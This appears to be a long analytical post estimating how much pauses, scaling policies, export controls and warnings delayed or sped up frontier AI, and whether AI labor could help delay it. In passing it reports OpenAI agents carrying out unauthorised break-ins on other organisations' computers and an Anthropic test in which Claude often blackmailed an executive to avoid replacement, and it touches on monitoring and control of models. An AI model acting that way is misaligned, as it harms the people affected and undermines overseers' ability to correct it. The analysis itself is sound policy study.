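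Critics could also demand that companies keep their old promises. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their commitments to stop and telling them to honour these. He included Anthropic's 2023 promise, which the company had withdrawn in February. None of the three agreed to the general halt he wanted.

### Whether fright would have been enough

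A company whose software has broken into somebody else's computers has reasons to switch it off that don't depend on a policy document or an open letter. Sanders called the July breach a clear violation of federal law. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike lawsuits. Altman said the breach was the first he had experienced "viscerally".

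This explanation seems sufficient for the two weeks in the summer and the 11 days in September, when OpenAI isolated its systems, repaired them, tested them and restarted, as a careful software firm would after a break-in. Google's behaviour supports the same reading, because written rules evidently weren't enough to make a developer slow down. Google had a framework much like OpenAI's, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

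Fright is a weaker explanation for the hold on OpenAI's largest run. The company kept the run on hold while it trained smaller models and looked for more evidence that they were aligned, which companies don't normally do to recover from a breach. It could look for that evidence because researchers had spent years working on ways to measure alignment and monitor a model's reasoning.

Pressure from employees also has roots in the earlier period. A threat to resign over safety is effective only if the company employs people who care about safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

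The earlier work therefore probably affected how long the pauses lasted, and what the companies did with the time, more than whether they happened. A stronger test would be to compare them with a developer that had a similar breach but no scaling policy and few safety staff. If that developer paused for as long and demanded the same evidence of alignment, the groundwork would deserve little credit.

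### How long the frontier waited

OpenAI's largest run could have lost about seven weeks to the hold in July and August and the 11-day pause in September. Other research continued. Experiments per researcher reached their highest recorded level in mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, according to Fortune (2026). By then OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, by the company's own count (OpenAI, 2026). The pauses did have some effect, as OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". A reasonable guess is that they delayed its next generation of models by half of the seven weeks.

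The delay to the frontier is smaller, because Google kept going. The delay could be no longer than OpenAI's lead, and leads at the frontier have typically been about seven weeks. The researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued in August that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for others to follow, but Google didn't. InfoCom reports that OpenAI later complained that pausing had hurt its competitive position, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

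| | Delay to the developer | Chance it was far enough ahead to matter | Share not recovered later | Expected delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to October | 3.5 weeks | one half | one half | 0.9 weeks |
| Anthropic, November to January | 6 weeks | one third | one half | 1 week |

The last two inputs are guesses. The total is about two weeks, though the evidence is consistent with anything from zero to seven weeks. Anthropic's share of this is still to come, since a model whose pre-training starts in January will reach the public well into 2027. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is true of Anthropic's position, but it overstates the effect on the frontier if a rival is close behind.

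Two lasting changes could add a little delay. One is OpenAI's new monitoring, which the company estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If the monitoring took up 5% of the company's total compute, the compute formula applied to Chinese developers would give a lag of about a week.

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. If the new model made that research 20% faster than the old one does, each 14-day wait would delay the research by a little over two days, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by 10 to 15 days.

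Neither release dates nor index scores show a delay of this size. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI's first announcement about its hacking ability, so that finding can't have delayed the release by more than four weeks. The model scored slightly above Epoch AI's trend line at release. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November.

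The longest delays were to releases, and delaying a release does not necessarily slow training. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei said this probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has since put general release of its newest frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

If the work of 2022 to 2025 deserves a third of the credit for the pauses, mostly for the longer hold in August and the delay in November, it delayed frontier AI by less than five days in 2026.

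## Whether the safety movement also sped AI up

The estimates so far mostly count delays. Some critics, including people who fear AI, think the same movement sped AI up by much more than it delayed it. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj argues that people worried about AI worked out how to scale language models and how to turn them into useful assistants, both of which were essential to building the systems they feared. But henryaj admits that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

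The charge that the safety movement sped AI up covers actions as far back as 2015, including those of many people who never tried to slow AI. "Safety-minded" here describes anyone who worked on AI, funded it or wrote about it partly because they feared catastrophe.

### OpenAI and the scaling of GPT

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared that Google would build powerful AI without enough care. Critics conclude that early warnings about superintelligence inspired the company that later started the AI race.

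OpenAI sped AI up most by scaling its models. Dario Amodei, who had joined as a safety researcher, helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 he and several colleagues published "scaling laws", which showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers increase its size, data and compute. A company could now estimate how much better a larger model would perform before paying to train it. According to a passage from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, quoted by henryaj, Microsoft was about to deliver a computer with 10,000 Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some preferred to scale up more gradually.

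Those doubts are the best evidence that particular people mattered, because other companies might have hesitated even longer. Paul Christiano, who also did safety research at OpenAI, partly agrees. In the comments on his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says the main argument that the movement did harm is that safety-minded people helped train language models.

The best reply to the claim that the safety movement sped AI up is that people outside it had already laid most of the groundwork. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that mainstream language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and that Alec Radford introduced GPT's training method at OpenAI without any connection to alignment. Google had the design, the chips and the money, so it might have scaled up a little later anyway.

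The harshest critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. It would have brought later models forward by less. By the same formula used for a race that starts late, if the race began two years early and raised the pace by 25%, later models arrived about five months early, or about 11 months early at the upper limit of 87%. Both figures are too low if OpenAI had also raised the pace before the race, and the true figure is zero if Google would have started the race just as soon.

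### Human feedback and ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Christiano, Amodei and others published an early version in 2017, and OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

Christiano wanted a basic method that worked, so researchers could study its failures and build better methods on it. He argues that human feedback mattered little to companies' profits at the time and that others would have developed it once it mattered more. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. By his estimate, he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

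Oliver Habryka objected that ChatGPT had just set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that human feedback was almost the only thing separating it from GPT-3. As they argued, the two came closer on the money than on what it would do:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI that ChatGPT added | $10 billion is plausible if total investment is $200 to 500 billion | about $10 billion |
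| Effect of each dollar | not weighted | three to five times the average, because more of it goes towards AGI |
| Time lost by releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Part played by human feedback | small, since training on good example dialogues would have done about as well | at least half |

Habryka's figures imply that human feedback cost at least four to eight weeks.

Two comparisons are relevant to the last row. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that raters scored highly, and trained the next with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. Another commenter had tested the older version in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better from the first day. The training method may not explain all of the difference, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data.

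The other comparison is the Bing chatbot that scolded its users. Habryka accepted an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and called the result "economically unviable". A critic replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without human feedback did not. The comparisons suggest that human feedback did more to prevent terrible answers than to improve good ones. Large companies care a great deal about terrible answers, so Christiano's estimate of a few days is probably too low. Habryka's estimate is right only if ChatGPT's success depended heavily on human feedback, but free access and a simple chat window also contributed. Two or three weeks seems a reasonable guess.

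Participants also debated the reply that "somebody else would have done it". One commenter argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing for safety either. The answer was that doing things sooner matters, and is the main effect of most science. That is a good answer, but it applies to the work's harms as well as its benefits.

### Anthropic and xAI as competitors

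Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with early funding from investors who shared their concerns about AI safety. By 2024 Anthropic was competing at the frontier, where its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. The Decoder has counted 17 more changes of leader since then. A developer that expects to lose the lead within weeks has good reason to work faster.

Anthropic's defenders reply that its founders could have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists and that its engineers would otherwise have built models at OpenAI or Google. If so, the early investors made little difference, but Anthropic may still have sped AI up, because a third strong competitor puts pressure on the other two even if the total number of engineers stays the same. A 1% increase in the frontier's pace over the 22 months from March 2024 to the end of 2025 would have brought models about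 a week early, and a 10% increase about two months early, but no measurement narrows that range.

The letter asking for a six-month pause didn't cause Musk to start xAI, because he had already registered the company in Nevada when he signed. He announced xAI less than four months later, and it went on to train the largest models of the period. His signature did make it easier for executives to dismiss the letter as a rival's tactic.

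xAI also seems to have added little to the frontier by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's table, Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, exactly level with OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. GPT-5 beat that score the next month with roughly an eighth of the compute, although Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. In April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta was still 12 points behind OpenAI's best model.

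Some of xAI's chips would otherwise have gone to its competitors. If this left the leading developers with 5% less compute, the formula used for Chinese developers gives a delay of about a week. If competition from xAI made them 2% faster between Grok 3's release and the end of 2025, they gained nearly a week, which roughly cancels the delay.

### Warnings that advertised AI's power

Investors and governments who are warned that AI could soon outthink humanity may also conclude that it is worth having. Habryka made this point in 2022 about the activities Larsen and colleagues proposed. The usual historical comparison is the physicist Leo Szilard. According to henryaj, Szilard first withheld his findings on nuclear chain reactions and urged colleagues to do the same, but he pressed the US government to build a bomb when he came to believe that Germany was working on one.

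Some critics expect Washington to repeat this pattern, arguing that a government convinced of AI's importance will develop it for military use instead of stopping it. American policy up to 2025 partly fits this prediction, but rivalry with China is enough to explain it without any influence from safety advocates.

Some warnings were meant to alarm people. In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a fictional job in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and it often did. A member of the company's alignment team said the point was to have "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). The intended audience was policymakers. An investor who read about the test would have learned that Claude could plan and act on its own, but Anthropic also claimed this in its ordinary product announcements.

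The best reply to the charge that safety warnings sped AI up is that ChatGPT was already drawing attention to the technology. Anyone could try it from November 2022, and *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* reproduces an estimate that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. An open letter could add little to that. Christiano guesses that 2 to 5% more investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer. On that basis, warnings would have brought AGI about three days closer if they raised investment by 1%, and two weeks closer if they raised it by 5%. Before 2022, when few people took the technology seriously, a warning could have had a much greater effect.

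### Which acts belong in the verdict

A verdict on the efforts to slow AI should include any harm they did, but not acts that would have happened even if nobody had tried to slow AI.

OpenAI's founding, the scaling of GPT and the work on human feedback all came before 2022 and had purposes other than slowing AI, so they can't be blamed on the pause letter or the scaling policies. They do matter a lot for judging whether the safety movement as a whole has helped its cause, and a donor or a graduate choosing a career should weigh them.

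Anthropic's frontier models and xAI both date from this period, but neither depended on a campaign to slow AI, with one possible exception. If Anthropic's scaling policy persuaded worried engineers to join who would otherwise have stayed out of frontier work, their contribution to its models counts against the policy. Any speedup caused by warnings published between 2022 and 2025 counts in full, because persuading people of the danger was the main method the advocates proposed.

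Anyone who credits the safety movement with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 should also count the movement's role in creating Claude.

### When developers make up lost time

Delays and head starts can both shrink over time. Christiano relies on this to defend his research on human feedback. He argues that avoiding human feedback would have slowed investment at first, but that investment would then have grown faster from a lower base, cancelling most of the delay. A critic who accepts that AI development mostly catches up after a pause should also accept that most of the lead from an acceleration fades.

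Whether a pause lasts depends on which input is scarce and whether it keeps piling up while developers wait:

- If chips are scarce and companies keep installing them, developers resume with larger clusters and make up much of the delay. If the pause leads companies to order fewer chips, the delay lasts.
- If money is scarce, developers catch up only if investors keep funding them without new products to sell.
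- If ideas are scarce, it depends on where they come from. Researchers can go on thinking and reading during a pause, but they can't learn from training runs that don't happen.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, provides equations for the case in which chips keep piling up. Compute quadruples every year, and research speed grows with its square root, so research gets twice as fast each year. A developer that stops for six months comes back with twice the compute and works about 1.4 times as fast as when it stopped. For a pause of *p* months, a level of capability that was due *t* months after the pause began arrives late by

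(12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + (2^(*p*/12) − 1) / 2^(*t*/12)) months

| When the level was due | Delay left from a six-month pause |
|---|---|
| at the start of the pause | 6 months |
| one year later | 3.3 months |
| two years later | 1.7 months |
| three years later | 0.9 months |

So *c*, the share of the delay that developers make up, is close to half after one year and 85% after three. Gan built the model for a future in which AI has automated software engineering, and assumed that a pause doesn't affect the supply of chips.

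Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI models reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast doesn't account for AI researchers possibly speeding up progress without more chips. The model fits well in its main test, which uses 30 data points from two families of models, but Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't consider the test decisive.

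These models give opposite answers because they make different assumptions about chips. A short pause by one laboratory barely affects how many chips Nvidia makes, so Gan's equations fit it better. ChatGPT led to heavy investment in data centres, so an act that hastened or delayed the start of that investment should have had a more lasting effect.

Past cases help little with the choice. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes optical fibre, whose capacity stalled and then rose quickly back to its old trend. Nobody had ordered that pause, though. The next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once, and progress resumed when all three were ready. The study also describes the 1974 ban on experiments with recombinant DNA, which was replaced a year later by strict guidelines, so researchers never regained their earlier freedom. One objection, in a comment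 on the AI Impacts blog, is that AI may differ from most technologies because its bottleneck is compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses.

#### What happened from 2023 to 2025

Grok 3 returned to the compute trend after a 14-month gap, which suggests that xAI caught up in chips. But xAI didn't take a lasting lead, so chips alone were evidently not enough to make up lost ground.

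The faster progress after GPT-4's year as the leading model is more like the case of optical fibre, because no pause had delayed the idea behind reasoning models.

Followers caught up quickly throughout the period. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that pauses alone can likewise learn from its competitors, and would probably make up most of the time lost in a short pause, but if the whole frontier pauses, there is no one ahead to learn from.

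Gan cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The rival would take longer because it would have no leader to follow. That extra time may disappear during a long pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts from the same 12 months and projects that the catch-up time would fall to under six months after both sides had observed a pause for two years.

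No leading developer announced a halt to frontier training between 2023 and 2025, so there is no pause from which to measure *c*. For a short pause by all the leading developers, a fair guess for *c* is a half after one year, and the share would rise after that.

### The estimates side by side

In this table, positive numbers are months of delay to frontier AI, and negative numbers are months of speedup. The verdict on efforts to slow AI excludes the last three rows and Anthropic's frontier models.

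| Case | Low | High | Assumption that matters most | Possible offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4 held back, and joint pledges | 0 | 2 | how much the race after ChatGPT raised the pace | OpenAI may have hurried ChatGPT out because of Claude |
| Pause letter and laws | 0 | 1 | whether executives used the letter as cover for caution | organised opposition to later laws |
| Scaling policies | 0 | 1 | how much technical work they took up | worried engineers joined Anthropic |
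| Chip export controls | −1 | 1 | whether China would otherwise have led | more chips for American developers |
| Earlier work's share of the 2026 pauses | 0 | 0.5 | how much credit that work deserves | Google kept training |
| Warnings, 2022 to 2025 | −0.5 | 0 | how much investment they attracted | more support for slowing down |
| Anthropic's frontier models | −2 | 0 | how much a further competitor raised the pace | its engineers would have worked for rivals |
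| xAI | −0.2 | 0.2 | whether competition outweighed the chips it took | none of note |
| Human feedback, 2017 to 2020 | −2 | 0 | how much ChatGPT's success depended on it | others would have developed it |
| OpenAI and early scaling, 2015 to 2020 | −11 | 0 | how long Google would have waited | a head start fades |

Adding up a column would be a mistake, partly because some rows depend on the same unknown, which is how much the race after ChatGPT raised the pace. If it raised the pace a lot, holding back Claude gained more time, but human feedback and OpenAI's early work also lost more time. An estimate that assumes a large effect for the first row therefore has to assume large effects for the last two.

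Some rows also count the same months as others. ChatGPT needed OpenAI, large models and human feedback, and removing any one of them might have delayed the race. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gives the example of two founders who would each have given up without the other. Each can truthfully claim credit for the whole company, so adding their contributions counts it twice. The delays also start at different dates, and one from 2022 may have mostly disappeared by the time one from 2026 begins.

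The rough totals in both columns below are based on the assumption that the race made AI progress 25% faster. The left column counts only the efforts to slow AI and their side effects, using the best guess for each. The right column compares the real world with one that had no safety-minded people from 2015 onwards, assuming that these people started the race two years early and that competition from Anthropic later made frontier progress 5% faster.

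| | Efforts to slow AI, in days | Everything since 2015, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4 held back | 21 | 0 |
| Letter, laws and scaling policies | 7 | 7 |
| Chip export controls | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier work's share of the 2026 pauses | 4 | 4 |
| Warnings | −3 | −3 |
| Race started two years early | not counted | −145 |
| Anthropic's competition | not counted | −35 |
| Total | 29 | −172 |

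The first row is zero in the right column because, without safety-minded people, there would have been no Claude to hold back, and perhaps no GPT-4. Frontier AI arrived about four weeks later than it otherwise would have according to the left column, and more than five months earlier according to the right. The right column's total depends almost entirely on whether somebody else would have scaled language models just as soon. If so, the 145 days become zero, and frontier AI arrived about four weeks early.

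Counting only 2022 to 2025, whether the safety movement slowed AI or sped it up overall depends mainly on Anthropic. If competition from Anthropic raised the pace of frontier AI by more than about 4% from March 2024 onwards, it cancelled all the time gained by the efforts to slow AI. Epoch AI's estimate of the pace in those years is far too uncertain to show a 4% difference.

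## What the record implies for using AI labor to delay

People did nearly all the work that gained safety advocates a few weeks. AI systems can now do much of what researchers and analysts do, so advocates could use some of this labor to slow AI development as well as to do alignment research.

Many advocates had a related plan in 2024. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher (not the China specialist who testified to Congress), describes its three steps in *Have we already lost?* (2026):

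1. Buy time, mainly through conditional promises such as the scaling policies.
2. Build AI models that can double or triple the pace of research but are still weak enough to control, and get useful work out of them.
3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions before anyone builds superintelligence.

The planners assumed nobody could halt AI development yet, and that people couldn't solve alignment in time without help from AI. Chan recalls that the third step received the least effort and that many hoped to "wing it". A commenter replied that this was the plan of one circle, not the whole field.

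In the second part of *Have we already lost?*, Chan lists what went wrong. The companies' promises didn't hold, and AI progressed so fast that he can't rule out nearly full automation of programming by 2028. The most ambitious alignment research mostly didn't succeed. Anthropic came to employ most of the field's talent, and he thinks the field lost its independence as a result. The Trump administration openly opposed AI safety. He still doesn't think the advocates have lost, partly because simple methods of aligning current models have worked better than he expected. The proposal depends on these methods working, because AI labor is useful only if the models do the work honestly.

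The 2024 plan was to buy time first and then use AI labor. Using AI labor to buy the time would make sense if the earlier efforts failed because they lacked labor that AI can supply.

### What was scarce from 2022 to 2025

| Effort | What mainly limited it | Could more AI labor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4 held back | a rival launched a chatbot, and the companies had no agreement | hardly |
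| Pause letter | the heads of the leading companies refused, and nobody could have checked a pause | only with the checking |
| California's SB 1047 | the governor's veto, after opposition from industry | hardly |
| Scaling policies | ambiguous tests, unattainable security standards and competition | yes, with tests and security |
| Chip export controls | smuggling, and no plan to use the lead for a slowdown | yes, with enforcement |

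A shortage of working hours rarely decided whether efforts to slow AI succeeded. It doesn't explain even the gap in the first chip rules, which officials understood about ten months before they fixed it. Advocates more often lacked convincing evidence or a way to verify a pause, and most of all they lacked decision-makers with a reason to stop. The Hugging Face breach immediately gave OpenAI such a reason.

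Employees of the leading companies put more weight on missing tools. In their 2026 petition, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they describe "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone and add that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. If they are right, AI labor could achieve more than the record suggests, because it can help build those tools.

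### Evidence of danger

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* lists ways AI labor could help people judge risk. AI models could design and run tests, check a developer's argument that its model is safe, and create deliberately flawed models for researchers to study. Such work might narrow the grey zone that helped undo Anthropic's promise to pause.

How much AI labor helps depends on which danger is being tested. Tests of hacking ability run on computers, so more AI labor should speed them up. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical. Tests of biological dangers are harder to speed up, because the best evidence comes from trials in which people attempt laboratory work. An AI model can plan such a trial and analyse the results, but it can't make cells grow faster.

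Better evidence can also show that a model is harmless, which removes a reason to wait. That would be a good result, but it wouldn't buy time. A company also has a conflict of interest if its own model helps decide whether the company must stop.

Carlsmith considers forecasting especially promising, because events eventually show which forecasts were right and developers can train models on the results. But a forecast buys time only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI didn't act on its own forecasters' prediction about GPT-4.

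### Verification and agreements

If rivals agree to pause, each needs a way to check on the other. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares the tools for this to those used in nuclear arms control. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government and industry to develop the AI tools together. Its *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes a consortium to build prototypes, and hardware on which outsiders could test them.

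AI models can write monitoring software and then search for ways to cheat it. But people still have to make and install the hardware, and governments have to let inspectors in. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that major powers may refuse intrusive checks, especially at sensitive sites, although the START nuclear treaties offer some precedent for such checks.

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas. Suppose the leader pauses while a cheat secretly continues with a share *q* of the leader's compute. If better algorithms go on halving the compute needed every eight months, the rate that Carlsmith cites, the cheat catches up after

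8 × log₂(1/*q*) months

With a tenth of the leader's compute, that takes a little over two years. With a hundredth, it takes about four and a half. The eight-month estimate has a range of five to 14 months, so a cheat with a tenth of the compute might need from 17 months to almost four years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI labor could speed it up again. If AI labor doubled the pace, it would halve all these times, so the same kind of labor that improves inspections could also help the cheat.

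Governments could try to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how they might check compliance, for instance through a technical body staffed by the countries that sign. Carlsmith worries that the surveillance needed for high confidence in compliance would itself be frightening. He also notes that the Soviet Union was able to run a huge biological weapons programme for years despite a treaty against it, because the treaty had no effective inspections.

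AI models could also draft agreements, but drafts aren't scarce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) already contains one that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban dangerous research. Scher et al. believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist.

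Deciding when development may resume is a harder problem, and AI labor might help with it. Carlsmith points out that an international body would have to study a country's safety case, including its most valuable secrets, and that the body's staff might include informants for rival governments. He mentions AI-assisted evaluation as a possible solution. In principle, an AI inspector could read the secrets, give a verdict and then be deleted. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and a pause would be necessary largely because nobody yet knows how to make such systems trustworthy.

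The best argument for this work is that it would be ready when a crisis makes people willing to use it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the required technology, laws and institutions an "Off Switch". It lists about 400 open questions, many of which AI models could work on now. If the companies had had a tested way to check on each other, they might have paused together in 2026, and the delay would no longer have depended on one company's short lead.

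### Persuasion

Persuasion is the use of AI labor that most directly targets the will to delay. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI models are. The team, mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations.

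In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated it again. The researchers assigned partners at random and didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI model or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on that scale.

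| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the randomly chosen laypeople could win up to £1,000, and the debaters included four world champions. The debaters still lost after coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI's main advantage seems to be volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

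In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

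We can learn little from these results about whether AI could persuade anyone to slow AI development. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few senators or chief executives would give an anonymous chatbot that much time. Most Americans already favoured some kind of pause in the 2023 poll that Tegmark cited, so public opinion was not the main obstacle. Advocates needed to persuade people with money or power at stake, and no experiment tested whether AI could do that.

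Opponents can also use AI to persuade. *The Closing Window* warns that AI companies may use their own models to win public support for continued development, and cites a company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Hackenburg and colleagues add that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. A campaign to slow AI might therefore depend on models from the companies it wants to slow.

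Using AI in this way could also amount to manipulation. In the experiments, messages with more factual claims tended to move opinions further, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which were true. An honest campaign could use only checked claims and reveal that an AI is writing. It might still be nearly as persuasive, since true claims worked about as well as false ones, and earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't weaken them. A secret campaign would risk the trust that advocates need, and many of them warn about the danger of mass persuasion by AI.

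### Delay or research

AI labor used for delay isn't available for alignment research. The debate over this trade-off goes back to the comments on *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), the first of the two posts by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez.

Suppose *N* equally productive people do safety research for a period *T*. Their total output is *N* × *T*. If one of them works on delay instead and lengthens the period by a fraction *s*, the output becomes

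(*N* − 1) × *T* × (1 + *s*)

If one of *N* researchers switches to delaying AI, the group's total research output stays the same when the delay lengthens the remaining time by a fraction of 1/(*N* − 1), or roughly 1/*N*. With 300 researchers and five years left, that person has to delay AI by about six days to do as much good as they would through direct research.

A commenter called Linch objected that about 30,000 people were advancing AI and only about 300 were working on alignment, so buying time should be about a hundred times less efficient. The number of developers does make six days harder to gain, but not necessarily in proportion, because a law or a shortage of chips can slow 30,000 people as easily as 300.

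The target of 1/*N* applies to one person. If a share *f* of the whole field moves from research to delay, fewer people are left to use the extra time. They have to gain a fraction *f*/(1 − *f*) of the period:

| Share of work moved to delay | Delay needed over five years | Or: needed increase in the chance of a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 months | 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 6.7 months | 11 points |
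| 20% | 15 months | 25 points |
| 50% | 60 months | 100 points |

By this standard, the efforts from 2022 to 2025 did badly. They gained roughly four weeks, which is 2.7% of a three-year period and enough to offset the loss of 2.6% of the field's work. If about 20% of alignment researchers worked on buying time throughout, as Larsen and colleagues estimated for 2022, the delay offset about an eighth of the work lost.

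This is too harsh in one respect, because the same work also produced better safeguards and some laws. Larsen and colleagues valued extra time just before human-level AI five to ten times as highly as extra time earlier on. If all four weeks of delay lasted until then, the delay would be worth as much as 12 to 21% of the field's work. But developers will probably have made up most of it by then.

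#### When AI labor is plentiful

Now suppose AI models raise the research workforce from 300 to the equivalent of 30,000. Someone who spends five years working on delay instead of research then has to delay frontier AI by only about an hour and a half in total to match what they would have contributed directly. This is because each hour of delay gives 30,000 workers another hour for research.

The table stays the same, however, and moving a tenth of all the work to delay still requires a delay of 6.7 months. Plentiful AI labor mainly strengthens the case for moving people, because a person who can negotiate with a government or inspect a data centre is hard to replace with AI, while one more researcher adds little to 30,000. Moving AI labor makes sense mainly where a shortage of skilled work is preventing a delay, as in verification.

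The comparison also changes if research has diminishing returns. If output grows only with the square root of the number of workers, the delay needed to justify moving a tenth of them falls from 6.7 months to 3.2. But work on delay has diminishing returns too. After many draft treaties, for example, another would add very little.

A pause can multiply AI labor only if its rules let existing models keep running and give them enough compute. OpenAI's September pause stopped internal use of its frontier models, so safety researchers couldn't use them either.

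#### When AI labor speeds up capabilities

AI labor will probably also speed up the development of more capable models. If it triples the pace, five years of progress will take 20 months. A seven-week lead will shrink to a little over two weeks, so using up the lead to delay will gain the same share of the period as before, while a delay of fixed length will gain a larger share. For example, a mandatory 30-day wait before a training run is 1.6% of five years but almost 5% of 20 months.

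Some alignment research also makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development, as training on human feedback did. Work on verification is less likely to do this, which is a point in favour of using AI labor to delay.

#### When the chance of success is low

An effort can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Carlsmith argues for judging extra effort by its expected value, which depends on how much it raises the chance of success. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a crisis in the next five years creates the will for a long pause. If working verification tools would raise the chance of an agreement after such a crisis from 20% to 30%, they would raise the overall chance of a pause by two percentage points. For a five-year pause, that would justify devoting about 2% of all safety work to building the tools.

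These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest making a steady effort to prepare for a pause rather than moving half the field to that work. A much larger effort would be justified only if it changed the chance of a pause by far more than any effort before 2026 seems to have done.

The calculation also leaves out the downsides of delay. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Safe superintelligence might remove both risks, so delaying it means living with them longer. He concludes that to be worthwhile, each year of delay should cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and he thinks at least the first few years would easily do so.

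### Carlsmith's case for doing both

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI labor, but he also wants serious work on restraint. Even if AI models do most of the research, they need time to do it. He doubts that AI labor will help as much with restraint, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions.

He also argues in *AI for AI safety* that if people can sustain only one long pause, they should save it for a "sweet spot" when AI models are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet overpower humanity. Pausing earlier would waste most of the benefit of AI labor, and pausing later would mean working with models that could take over.

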